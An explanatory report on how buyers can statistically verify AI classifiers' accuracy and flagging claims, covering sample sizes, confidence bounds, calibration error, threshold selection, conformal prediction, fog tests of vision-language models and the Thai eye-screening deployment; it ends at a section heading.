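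Even careful labellers make mistakes, and these matter most when the promise is strict. Suppose 500 accepted outputs contain 5 real errors, so that 99% are right. If the labellers get 2% of claims wrong, they will mark about 10 correct outputs as errors. The insurer will then count about 15 errors and measure 97%, so it can't confirm a 99% promise with these labels. A common remedy is to have two people label each claim independently and a third settle any disagreement. If the insurer rechecks the outputs marked wrong, it should also recheck a random share of those marked right, because rechecking only the first group can remove errors from the count but never add any.

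### How many labels are enough?

For an accuracy promise, only accepted outputs count. Suppose the insurer checks *n* of them and finds no errors. If the true accuracy were only 95%, the chance of such a clean sample would be 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at *n* = 59. So 59 accepted outputs without an error support a 95% promise at 95% confidence. The two figures mean different things. The promise is about how many outputs are right, and the confidence means that a system whose accuracy is no better than the target would pass the test at most 5% of the time. For a target accuracy *a* and an allowed chance *δ* of a false pass, the formula is

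$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln a}$$

To show with 95% confidence that outputs are at least 95% accurate, a buyer needs 59 outputs with no errors. Showing 99% accuracy takes 299. Brom gives 58 and 298 because that calculation is Bayesian, and its starting assumption has the same effect as one extra correct output.

Most samples contain some errors. If the insurer finds *k* errors among *n* accepted outputs, it can calculate the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the error rate *u* that solves

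$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i}=0.05$$

If the error rate were *u*, the insurer would see *k* or fewer errors only 5% of the time, so 1 − *u* is a lower bound on accuracy at 95% confidence. The bound holds even though the insurer can't know beforehand how many claims a threshold will accept. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves that, for a fixed threshold and a given number of accepted outputs, the number of errors among them follows the binomial distribution that the formula assumes.

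With 15 errors among 500 accepted outputs, measured accuracy is 97% and the lower bound is about 95.4%, which supports a promise of 95% accuracy. With 20 errors, measured accuracy is 96%, but the lower bound is about 94.2%, which is too low to support the promise. A system that was right exactly 95% of the time would produce 20 or fewer errors in about 18% of such samples. A sample of 500 supports the promise only if it contains 16 or fewer errors.

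To refute a 95% promise at the same confidence, the insurer would have to find at least 34 errors among the 500. Finding 17 to 33 errors neither supports nor refutes the promise, so the insurer would need more labels.

Small samples mostly hurt good systems. The table gives the chance of passing a test of a 95% promise:

| True accuracy of accepted outputs | 59 labels, no errors allowed | 500 labels, up to 16 errors allowed |
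|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 3% |
| 96% | 9% | 22% |
| 97% | 17% | 67% |
| 98% | 30% | 97% |
| 99% | 55% | over 99% |

A system that is right 99% of the time would fail the 59-label test almost half the time, so 59 is a minimum and not a sensible plan. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) makes the same point about its own formula, which gives a necessary number of labels but does not guarantee a pass. To plan properly, the insurer has to guess the true error rate *e*₁ and compare it with the promised maximum *e*₀. For an 80% chance of passing, it needs roughly

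$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.64\sqrt{e_0(1-e_0)}+0.84\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)}}{e_0-e_1}\right)^2$$

accepted outputs. For a 95% promise, this gives about 250 if the true accuracy is 98%, 630 if it is 97% and 2,700 if it is 96%. At 50% coverage, the insurer would have to draw twice as many claims to get that many accepted ones.

The number of outputs a buyer needs to check also depends on the formula. Some software uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid but much looser than the exact bound for counted errors. In an example from *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026), certifying a 5% error limit took 149 error-free outputs with the exact bound and 1,520 with Hoeffding's.

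Every subgroup needs its own labels. If only 30 of the 500 accepted claims were handwritten, even a perfect result on them could not support a promise of 95% accuracy for handwritten claims. The insurer can draw more claims from small groups, as long as it gives those claims less weight when it calculates overall figures. Testing more groups also makes it more likely that one passes by chance. If 20 subgroups all had an accuracy just below 95%, one of them would pass on average. Dividing the allowed 5% chance of a false pass among the 20 tests limits the overall risk to 5%, but raises the minimum from 59 error-free outputs to 117 per group.

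Using the same number of labels for each language doesn't guarantee equal results either. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested whether thresholds for Perplexity Decider, a typed decision model, could be certified separately in each language. With 500 labels and a 5% error limit, certification succeeded in 100% of random splits for English and 12% for Khmer.

A vendor might make a looser claim, that the software *can be configured* to keep 90% of inputs with at most 10% errors. Showing that one threshold fails doesn't refute this, since the vendor can suggest another. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (Cieślak and Czyżewski, 2026) analyses a test that rejects the claim only if every permitted rule fails its own test. This test needs no correction for the number of rules, because if the claim is true, at least one rule works, and the buyer can wrongly reject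 the claim only by wrongly rejecting that rule.

But the buyer needs more labels when the vendor has more freedom. Suppose the vendor may accept any combination of up to *K* score ranges, promises a coverage of *κ*, and misses the error limit by at least *γ* whatever it chooses. Then the number of labels grows roughly as

$$\frac{K(1-\kappa)}{\kappa\gamma^2}$$

Refuting the vendor's claim takes fewer labels when coverage is high, because the vendor can flag fewer outputs. In simulations with *K* = 4, the vendor's freedom to choose which outputs to flag added 4.4 times as many labels at 50% coverage as at 90%.

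### What a small sample does to the ECE

Two errors shift a measured ECE in opposite directions. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calls them binning bias and statistical bias.

Binning bias makes the ECE too low, because scores that are too high and too low cancel out within a bin, as some of Model B's did. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that binning can never raise the true calibration error and can hide nearly all of it. They measured a related calibration error, based on squared gaps, for an ImageNet classifier after Platt scaling. The error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed it was at least twice as high.

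Statistical bias makes the ECE too high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives scores that are all close to 0.90, and the insurer sorts 300 outputs by score into ten bins of 30. On average each bin should contain 27 correct outputs, but by chance some will contain 25 and others 29. The ECE ignores whether each gap is positive or negative, so the gaps don't cancel, and the insurer should expect an ECE of about 0.042 from this model. With 3,000 outputs it would still be about 0.014. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) explains that using more bins reduces the binning bias but leaves fewer outputs in each bin. The insurer therefore can't eliminate both biases with a small sample.

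Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from weather forecasting. It works on squared gaps and subtracts the part that chance alone would produce:

$$\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\left[(\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b)^2-\frac{\mathrm{acc}_b(1-\mathrm{acc}_b)}{n_b-1}\right]$$

For a bin of 30 outputs with an average score of 0.90 and 26 correct, the squared gap between average score and accuracy is 0.0011 and the correction is 0.0040. Subtracting the correction gives a negative number, so the bin contains no evidence of miscalibration. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of labels a buyer needs for a reliable estimate grows with the number of bins under the ordinary formula, but only with the square root of the number of bins under the corrected one.

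*A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives a confidence interval for a corrected estimate of this kind. *V-ECE* (2026) learns the relation between score and accuracy on one part of the data and measures the calibration error on another, so a poorly learned relation can make the estimate too low but not too high.

In a simpler check, the insurer keeps the scores and simulates whether each output is right, so that an output with a score of 0.90 has a 0.90 probability of being right. It then calculates the ECE of the simulated data and repeats both steps 1,000 times. If the real ECE is higher than at least 950 of the simulated ones, the scores are probably miscalibrated. Otherwise, the real ECE is only weak evidence of miscalibration.

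The upward bias is largest in small subgroups. Brom tested the multilingual version of Laya, an open typed decision model, on requests in Portuguese. After temperature scaling, its ECE was 0.045 overall and 0.312 for the worst category of request, but Brom warns that part of this gap comes from the small number of items per category. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by building simulated tasks in which they knew the true probability of every outcome. Even those true probabilities had a positive multicalibration error when they measured it from sampled labels.

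The AUROC needs no bins, but its precision depends heavily on how many errors the sample contains. Brom's English test of Jev had 1,000 items but only 38 errors, so its AUROC of 0.894 had a 95% interval from 0.833 to 0.944. A buyer who compared two products on samples like that could not tell an AUROC of 0.88 from one of 0.91.

### Why a threshold that just reaches the target often fails

Suppose the insurer labels 2,000 claims and splits them at random into two halves. On one half it gets this accuracy–coverage curve:

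| Threshold | Accepted, of 1,000 | Errors | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 200 | 3 | 98.5% |
| 0.95 | 350 | 9 | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 500 | 16 | 96.8% |
| 0.85 | 600 | 24 | 96.0% |
| 0.80 | 700 | 35 | 95.0% |

A threshold of 0.80 accepts the most claims while still reaching the 95% target, but it will fail to keep a 95% promise on new data about half the time. A measured accuracy of 95.0% on 700 claims has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so the true accuracy is about as likely to be below 95% as above it. Zhou and Wang found that thresholds chosen this way broke a 5% error limit in 49% to 73% of synthetic trials.

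Searching through many thresholds makes the problem a little worse, because the search stops at a threshold where the sample happened to contain few errors, and that luck won't repeat. Cieślak and Czyżewski describe the same bias when someone picks the best-looking rule from any list. The problem disappears only when the target is easy. If the software is right on 98% of all claims, the insurer can accept all of its answers and will hardly ever miss a 95% target.

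The insurer can catch the mistake with the other half of the sample. It applies the chosen threshold to that half unchanged, counts the errors among the accepted claims and calculates the exact bound. This test is valid however the insurer chose the threshold, because it tests only one threshold on fresh data. A threshold whose true accuracy is about 95% will nearly always fail, so the insurer should pick one with some margin, such as a threshold of 0.90. If the threshold fails and the insurer tries another on the same half, the data are no longer fresh and the 5% limit on false passes doesn't hold.

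### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, found a way to choose a threshold and certify it on the same data. It works with any model, because it uses only scores and outcomes. For the insurer, the steps are:

1. Before looking at the data, fix the target (95%), the allowed chance of a false pass (5%) and a list of thresholds, ordered from strictest to loosest.
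2. At the strictest threshold, count the accepted outputs and the errors among them.
3. Calculate the p-value, which is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true accuracy were exactly 95%.
4. If the p-value is 0.05 or less, certify the threshold and move to the next one. Otherwise stop.
5. Use the loosest threshold certified before the stop.

In the table above, the p-values for 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90 are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.034, so all three pass. At 0.85 the p-value is 0.151 and the procedure stops. The insurer therefore uses 0.90 and accepts 50% of claims instead of the 70% that the obvious choice would have accepted. In this example, the guarantee requires 200 extra reviews per 1,000 claims.

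The insurer can run each test at the full 5% level because it goes down the list in order and stops at the first failure. It can certify a threshold that breaks the promise only if the first such threshold on the list passes by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. The usual alternative, the Bonferroni correction, allows the thresholds to be tested in any order but divides the 5% among them. With 100 thresholds, it would raise the minimum number of error-free outputs from 59 to 149.

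At a very strict threshold, the software may accept fewer than 59 claims, too few for the threshold to pass even with no errors. Brom skips such thresholds instead of counting them as failures. Brom also examines a rule that keeps testing after a failure and chooses the lowest threshold that passes. This rule usually accepts more outputs, but if it uses the same bound as Learn then Test, the chance of a broken promise can exceed 5% by as much as the chance that the two procedures choose different thresholds.

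The guarantee requires the labelled claims to be exchangeable with the later ones, and Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that each is an independent draw from the same source. The list of thresholds must also not depend on the data. Many people use the observed scores as the list, or fit a temperature on the same claims, and Brom notes that the guarantee is then only approximate. Each guarantee covers only one product, target and group of claims. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* states that certifying several configurations gives no joint guarantee.

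Learn then Test may also fail to certify any rule. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), the method found an acceptable rule for only 21.3% of the policies tested at a 5% error limit. More labels may help, but if some claims contain only the words "lost phone" and belong to household or travel about equally often, no threshold can get 95% of those claims routed correctly. The insurer would have to ask customers for more information or merge the household and travel teams.

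### When costs should set the threshold

An accuracy promise is about the average accepted output. If the insurer cares more about money, it can use the earlier formula, which sets the threshold at one minus the ratio of review cost to error cost. Accepting an output with probability *c* of being right costs (1 − *c*) × €100 on average, and reviewing it costs €8, so accepting is cheaper when *c* is above 0.92. This assumes that the reviewer always finds the right team.

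The formula needs calibrated scores because it treats the score as the probability of being right. In the insurer's table, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 adds 100 accepted claims, 8 of them wrong. The errors cost €800, and the insurer saves €800 on reviews. The software is slightly underconfident, since 92% of these claims are right but their scores are between 0.85 and 0.90. On the labelled data, total costs are lowest at thresholds of 0.90 and 0.85, at €5,600 per 1,000 claims. A threshold of 0.80 also meets the 95% target but costs €5,900, because 11 of the 100 claims it adds are wrong.

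Overconfident scores do more damage. Brom counted an error as equal to ten reviews and applied the resulting threshold of 0.90 to the multilingual version of Laya, again on requests in Portuguese. With the original scores, the average loss per item was equal to 0.99 reviews, barely below the 1.00 for reviewing everything. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.79. When an error counted as 100 reviews, the average loss was 3.04 before scaling and 1.28 after, so even the corrected scores did worse than reviewing everything.

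The buyer can avoid the formula by choosing the threshold with the lowest measured cost on labelled data. This doesn't require calibration, but it becomes unreliable when errors are very expensive, because the choice then depends on only a few errors. For a fine-tuned version of Laya, with an error costing as much as 100 reviews, the threshold chosen this way cost 0.90 per item on new data, compared with 0.59 for the formula's threshold.

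### Several answers instead of a flag

Conformal prediction replaces the flag with a set of possible answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the simplest version, which needs the probability of every class.

Suppose the insurer has 500 labelled claims and wants the right team to be in the set 95% of the time. For each claim, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the software gave to the right team, so the result is close to 1 when that probability was low. It then takes the 476th smallest of the 500 results, because ⌈501 × 0.95⌉ = 476. If that number is 0.88, the set for a new claim contains every team with a probability of at least 0.12. The burst-pipe claim, with probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, gets the single answer "household". A claim for a suitcase stolen from a car,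 with 0.50 for motor, 0.42 for household and 0.08 for travel, gets "motor or household".

If the claims are exchangeable, the chance that the set for a new claim contains the right team is at least

$$1-\alpha$$

where *α* is the allowed error rate, 0.05 here. This holds for any model, however poor its scores. Poor scores simply lead to larger sets, and random scores would lead to sets that contain nearly every team.

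This guarantee applies to all claims together, not to accepted outputs alone. Suppose that out of 1,000 claims, 700 get a single answer, which is right for 650 of them, and the other 300 get several answers that always include the right team. The sets contain the right team 95% of the time, as promised. But if the insurer accepts the single answers without review, only 92.9% of them are right. For this reason, *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) warns that the error figures of conformal prediction are not comparable with those of methods that control errors among accepted cases.

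Prediction sets are most useful when a person makes the final decision. A clerk who sees "motor or household" has fewer options to consider than one who sees only a low-confidence flag. If nobody will read the output, the insurer needs a threshold chosen with Learn then Test.

### Checking the outputs that nobody reviews

Once the software is in use, clerks review only the flagged claims, so their reviews show how many flags were unnecessary but not how many accepted outputs are wrong. If the software handles 10,000 claims a month at 80% coverage, clerks see 2,000. The other 8,000 could be 99% right or 85% right, and the reviewed claims would look the same. Customer complaints reveal only the missed errors that customers notice.

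The insurer therefore has to keep checking a random share of the accepted claims, with reviewers who don't know what the software decided. In simulations of changing data, Brom labelled 5% of accepted items. For the insurer, that would be 400 claims a month. Finding 12 errors or fewer among them would support a promise of 95% accuracy for that month. If the insurer checked only 100 claims, the limit would be one error.

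The insurer can also combine these checks with the flagged claims to recalculate the ECE and AUROC. Each checked claim represents 20 accepted ones, so it should count 20 times as much as a flagged claim. Without those weights, flagged claims would make up over 80% of the data instead of 20%, and the software would look much less accurate than it is.

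## How can a buyer test whether unfamiliar inputs are flagged?

The insurer can measure accuracy on ordinary claims because it can sample them at random. Hospitals can do the same with patients. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a Google eye-screening system on a random sample of 4,537 of the more than 600,000 people it had been used on.

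Nobody has a list of all the unfamiliar inputs the insurer's software might receive, which could include drone claims, claims written in Khmer, photographs sent by mistake, and damage to products that don't exist yet. Without such a list, a buyer can't draw a random sample of unfamiliar inputs. A promise to flag 90% of them therefore has no definite meaning, because the percentage depends on which inputs are counted. A buyer can only test how often the software flags specific kinds of input, such as drone claims or claims from the Portuguese branch.

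Ordinary traffic usually contains too few unfamiliar claims to test flagging. If they make up 1 claim in 1,000, the insurer would have to read about 59,000 claims to find 59 of them, the smallest number that could support a 95% flagging rate. The sample would also miss any kind of claim that first appears next year.

The insurer could learn a little more by having its staff list 200 kinds of claim that the software was never meant to handle, pick 59 at random, and test several examples of each. If the software passes on all 59, the arithmetic from the previous section supports the statement that it would pass on at least 95% of the list, though the list includes only the kinds of claim the staff thought of.

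### Building test sets a buyer can afford

Every test set needs ordinary claims mixed in, at a threshold fixed beforehand, because software that flagged everything would otherwise get a perfect result.

The easiest changed inputs to obtain usually come from elsewhere in the buyer's organisation, such as another branch, another language, a different scanner or claims from five years ago. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras on the Performance* (2022) used a similar set of eye photographs, which Thai clinics had taken on seven camera models with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. The right answers normally stay the same in such a set, so the insurer should count errors among the accepted outputs instead of expecting a flag on every input. A pass shows that the accepted outputs are still reliable at those sites or on those devices. A vendor could pass with a few lines of code that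 flag any file with an unusual format or language. Lee and Kang's detectors did something similar by learning to recognise particular datasets. The insurer can expose such a shortcut by converting ordinary claims to the new format and writing drone claims on the old form.

Even a small change in how a question is presented can matter. *OmniDecisionBench* (2026) describes a test of Jev 1.14, a version of TypeSafe's model that accepts images. The test used the same questions but showed the question text, the answer options or both as an image. When only the options were shown as an image, the error rate at a fixed coverage nearly tripled. The average gap between confidence and accuracy hardly changed, so a buyer who checked only that average would have missed the problem. In another test in the paper, thresholds set to keep errors at 5% on some datasets often allowed more than 5% on a dataset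 that wasn't used to set them.

Another source of unfamiliar inputs is the vendor's own documentation, which may name languages, document types or products that the software doesn't support. The insurer can collect examples of each and check that the software flags them. A pass shows that the software enforces its documented limits, but the vendor could achieve that by training on examples of those categories or, if drones are unsupported, by searching for the word "drone". The insurer should therefore include some drone claims that avoid the word and say "quadcopter" or "the thing my son flies in the garden" instead.

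If the buyer supplies the answer options, as with a typed decision model, it can also test the model by removing the correct one. For example, the insurer deletes "household" from the list of teams and resubmits household claims it has already labelled. The model passes if its confidence drops or it picks "none of these". This takes almost no extra work and follows the same idea as the missing-answer tests of language models.

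A model could pass that test by recognising a phrase. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that routes court documents and can choose "none of these". Each source of training data used one fixed description of that option, and the paper lists as a limitation that the model was not trained to handle other wordings. Such a model might do well with the familiar phrase and badly with "another team". The insurer should vary the wording. It should also offer the option when the right team is on the list, to see how often the model picks it needlessly.

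The insurer can test the software at no cost with blank, damaged or irrelevant inputs, such as an empty page, a scan that is half black, or a restaurant menu. If the software flags them, the insurer learns very little, since a simple check of file size or brightness would catch the empty page. A failure is more informative, because software that sends a blank page to the motor team with high confidence will probably not flag subtler problems either.

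### Vision-language models in fog

Damage is most useful as a test when the buyer can increase it step by step. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, did this with vision-language models (VLMs), which answer questions about images. They took 1,000 photographs, estimated how far away everything in them was, and added computer-generated fog. For a point with brightness *J* at distance *z*, the brightness in fog is

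$$I=Jt+B(1-t),\qquad t=e^{-3.912\,z/V}$$

where *B* is the brightness of the fog and *V* is the visibility, the distance at which a black object has almost disappeared. The typical scene was 13.8 metres away. At that distance, 42% of the original contrast remains when visibility is 62.5 metres, 3% at 15.6 metres and 0.1% at 7.8 metres.

They then drew a red box around one object and asked five small open models what it was, with four options. They recorded the probability of the chosen letter and the confidence percentage that the model stated. In separate runs they added a fifth option, worded either "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or "I don't know". One of the models, Qwen3-VL-2B, gave these results:

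| Visibility | Right answers | Average letter probability | Average stated confidence | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 8% | 1% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 85% | 53% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 93% | 64% |
| Blank grey image | 26% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 85% | 45% |

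Blind guessing gets 25%, so the model could see nothing useful at 1.95 metres, but its stated confidence had fallen only from 0.95 to 0.90. Fauzan and Surya also ran a version of the test under simulated water. Across all the images with visibility of 15.6 metres or less, only 45% of the answers that Qwen3-VL-2B gave a probability of at least 0.9 were right. Telling the model to give a low number when the image was unclear did not help. In light fog, though, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.98 at 62.5 metres, so a buyer who tested only in light fog would have missed the overconfidence.

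Three of the other models behaved similarly, with average letter probabilities between 0.68 and 0.84 in the densest fog. The largest, Qwen3-VL-4B, did lower its stated confidence, to 0.61.

The extra option worked better than any confidence score. When its wording gave unclear images as the reason for choosing it, these four models chose it more often as their accuracy fell. But this pattern did not hold when Fauzan and Surya switched to yes-or-no questions about the same objects. At 7.8 metres, the four models chose the option on at most 10% of these questions, although their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. A buyer should therefore test with the exact question format and wording it will use.

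The fifth model, SmolVLM2, chose "too unclear" on every question in dense fog, but also on 96% of questions about clear photographs, so its flags barely distinguished the two. It would have come first in a test that used only foggy images.

A vendor could also pass by using fog that is too thin. ImageNet-C, a standard way of damaging test photographs, has five levels of fog, which Fauzan and Surya estimated correspond to visibilities of about 55 to 110 metres. At these levels, all five models stayed within five percentage points of their accuracy on clear images. A vendor could have truthfully claimed robustness at the worst standard level, even though the models fail in thicker fog. The buyer should keep increasing the damage until accuracy falls to the level of guessing, and check whether the model flags more images before then.

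These results come from artificial fog and from models with 2 to 5 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The visibilities in metres are approximate because they depend on estimated distances. Fauzan and Surya suggest that a separate image-quality check, which rejects bad images before they reach the model, might be cheaper and more reliable, but they didn't test one.

### How many flags will be real?

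SmolVLM2 is an extreme example of a detector that raises too many false alarms. Even a much lower false-alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers when unfamiliar inputs are rare.

Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 1% are unfamiliar, and its detector flags 90% of the unfamiliar claims and 5% of the familiar ones. It flags 90 of the 100 unfamiliar claims and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. That makes 585 flags, of which only 15% are on unfamiliar claims. With the same detector, the result depends heavily on how common unfamiliar claims are:

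| Unfamiliar share of claims | Unfamiliar claims flagged | Familiar claims flagged | Share of flags that are on unfamiliar claims | Unfamiliar claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% | 1 |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10 |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 100 |

At €8 per review, the insurer pays about €452 for each unfamiliar claim it catches in the top row, €52 in the middle row and €12 in the bottom row. If an unfamiliar claim that slips through costs €100, the detector pays for itself only when more than about 0.5% of claims are unfamiliar. (This ignores any misrouted familiar claims that the extra reviews happen to catch.)

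If 1% of claims are unfamiliar, catching all 100 of them would raise the share of flags that are useful only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to 48%. False alarms cost money to review, and clerks who find nothing unusual in 85 out of 100 flagged claims may stop looking carefully.

The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure than the detection rate. When unfamiliar claims are rare, nearly all flags on ordinary traffic are false alarms, so the insurer can estimate the rate without labelling anything. In the 1% example, the detector flags 5.85% of all claims, which is close to the true false-alarm rate of 5%. The insurer can run the detector silently for a month, count the flags, and have clerks look at a sample of them. It needs to do this at every office because the rate depends on the local scanners, forms and habits, which a vendor's laboratory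 test doesn't reproduce.

### The eye clinics in Thailand

The best-documented case of a false-alarm problem that appeared only on site comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year but had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes during check-ups and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. The process could take up to ten weeks, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google Health had developed a deep-learning system that could detect signs of the disease with over 90% accuracy and, in principle, return a result in less than ten minutes.

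*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examined what happened when nurses in 11 Thai clinics used the system. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited the clinics to observe and interview the nurses, while a parallel study measured the system's accuracy.

Google had trained the system on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a certain quality as "ungradable". *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the system rejected these images because a blur or dark area can hide the feature a diagnosis depends on. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images.

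When the system rejected a photograph, the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Under the old arrangement, a specialist would have looked at the photograph remotely. Nurses were frustrated when they had to refer patients whose eyes looked healthy to them, and they sometimes wasted time retaking or editing a photograph. The system ran on remote computers, and Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

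The team then changed the study's rules so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable image together with the patient's medical records before anyone made a referral, which spared some patients a needless trip. The software still flagged images by the same standard, but the response to a flag was now less burdensome. An insurer could similarly have a clerk look briefly at each flagged claim before sending it for a full review.

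When the system accepted an image, it also allowed nurses to identify a patient who needed treatment and refer them immediately. But its accuracy of over 90% on the images it accepted did not show how many it would reject. An earlier validation on Thai patients, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019), could not have revealed the rejection problem because it analysed only gradable images.

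Another study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), measured the system's accuracy on 7,651 patients screened at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for specialists who checked the same images. It referred 31.5% of the patients, for reasons including disease and ungradable images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that 8% to 39% of images in that study were rejected. By October 2024, Google was nonetheless working with the health ministry to bring the system to Thai public hospitals (HIT Consultant, 2024).

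### Do other quality checks work better?

Rejection rates vary greatly with local conditions. In *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), staff used the same camera model under identical lighting, and 99.8% of 1,996 images were good enough to grade. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), a review of systems in clinical use, found rates of ungradable images from 3% to 24%. The Thai problem has recurred elsewhere. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Dobson, Jin and Whittaker, 2026) describes a pilot in which lay health workers took the photographs. The AI couldn't use images that weren't exact enough, so some patients might have to come back, and the workers needed several weeks of on-site support.

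Different products can also handle the same patients very differently. In one patient group in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025), IDx-DR could not analyse 25.5% of patients, while RetCAD advised leaving out eyes in 7%.

Some rejections are justified, since specialists can't read every photograph either. To tell these from false alarms, the buyer has to decide whose judgment counts, and experts disagree. The human readers in *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019) called between 3% and 27% of images ungradable. About half of patients with ungradable images have a significant eye disease, according to the same paper, so referring them is often justified. Comparison with a local expert can still show that a system is too strict. In one study covered by the *Barriers and Enablers* review, the AI rejected 36% of images and the ophthalmologist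 rejected 16%. Even if the AI rejected every image that the ophthalmologist did, it also rejected at least 20 of every 84 that the ophthalmologist could read, a false-alarm rate of at least 24%.

Published accuracy figures often exclude ungradable images. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites an earlier review in which nearly 31 studies had dropped such images before reporting their results. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (2024) removed 107 of 865 patients because of poor images and measured accuracy on the other 758. A clinic can't drop these patients, so buyers should ask for results on everyone who was photographed, with the rejected images counted separately.

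A quality check can also be far too lenient. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) tested three commercial systems on 250 patients in northern India, as a careful buyer might, with human graders as the standard. The systems correctly cleared between 14% and 96% of eyes without diabetic retinopathy. The researchers installed the most accurate system at a health centre in Punjab, where a trained optometrist took the photographs in a darkened room.

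The system rejected only 4 of 686 eyes there, but the human graders called 50 of the 686 ungradable, so the system had accepted 46 eyes that they could not assess. Of the 50, 21 had cataracts, which cloud the lens, and the system rejected none of those. In the first trial, the same system had accepted all 500 eyes, including 16 that the graders could not read. If a check misses all 16 such eyes, a buyer can conclude with 95% confidence that it catches fewer than about 17% of eyes like these.

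## What did outsiders find when they tested a product sold on its probabilities?

TypeSafe AI released Jev, a typed decision model, in September 2026. Unlike the makers of eye-screening software, who sell diagnoses, TypeSafe sells probabilities. According to AI Engineer, it trains Jev so that answers given a probability of 80% should be correct about 80% of the time. TypeSafe keeps Jev's internals private, so outsiders can test it only by sending it questions and checking its responses.

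### What a caller sends and receives

A request contains a "state", which is the text or data to be judged, and one or more questions about it. The three main types of question are a Choice, which picks one option from a list; a Score, which places the state on a scale of 2 to 10 described levels; and a Noul, which gives the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* says the answers are structured so that code can use them directly. In an example from Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*, a company sends a customer's card transactions and last message, and asks whether the customer wants a refund. The company's own software then uses the answer to select the next step.

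The insurer would send a claim and a Choice between its four teams. Jev might return 0.91 for household, 0.05 for motor, 0.03 for travel and 0.01 for injury, along with a "confidence" of 0.88. This last figure is the rescaled top probability mentioned earlier. With *k* options, the formula is

$$\text{confidence}=\frac{k\,p_{\max}-1}{k-1}$$

If an insurer meant to accept probabilities of 0.90 or more but compared the wrong figure with that threshold, it would flag this claim by mistake.

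In the launch announcement, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, founder Almeida (2026) writes that Jev "can't hallucinate". This is true only in the sense that Jev can't name a team that isn't on the list. It can still pick the wrong team and give it a high probability. TypeSafe writes more carefully in its documentation, quoted by Brom, that outcomes with a probability of 1.0 "should occur 100% of the time", but that such rates "describe groups of predictions, not a guarantee about any single answer". The first claim is unusually easy to test, because a single error at 1.0 contradicts it.

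### Calibration on 37 public datasets

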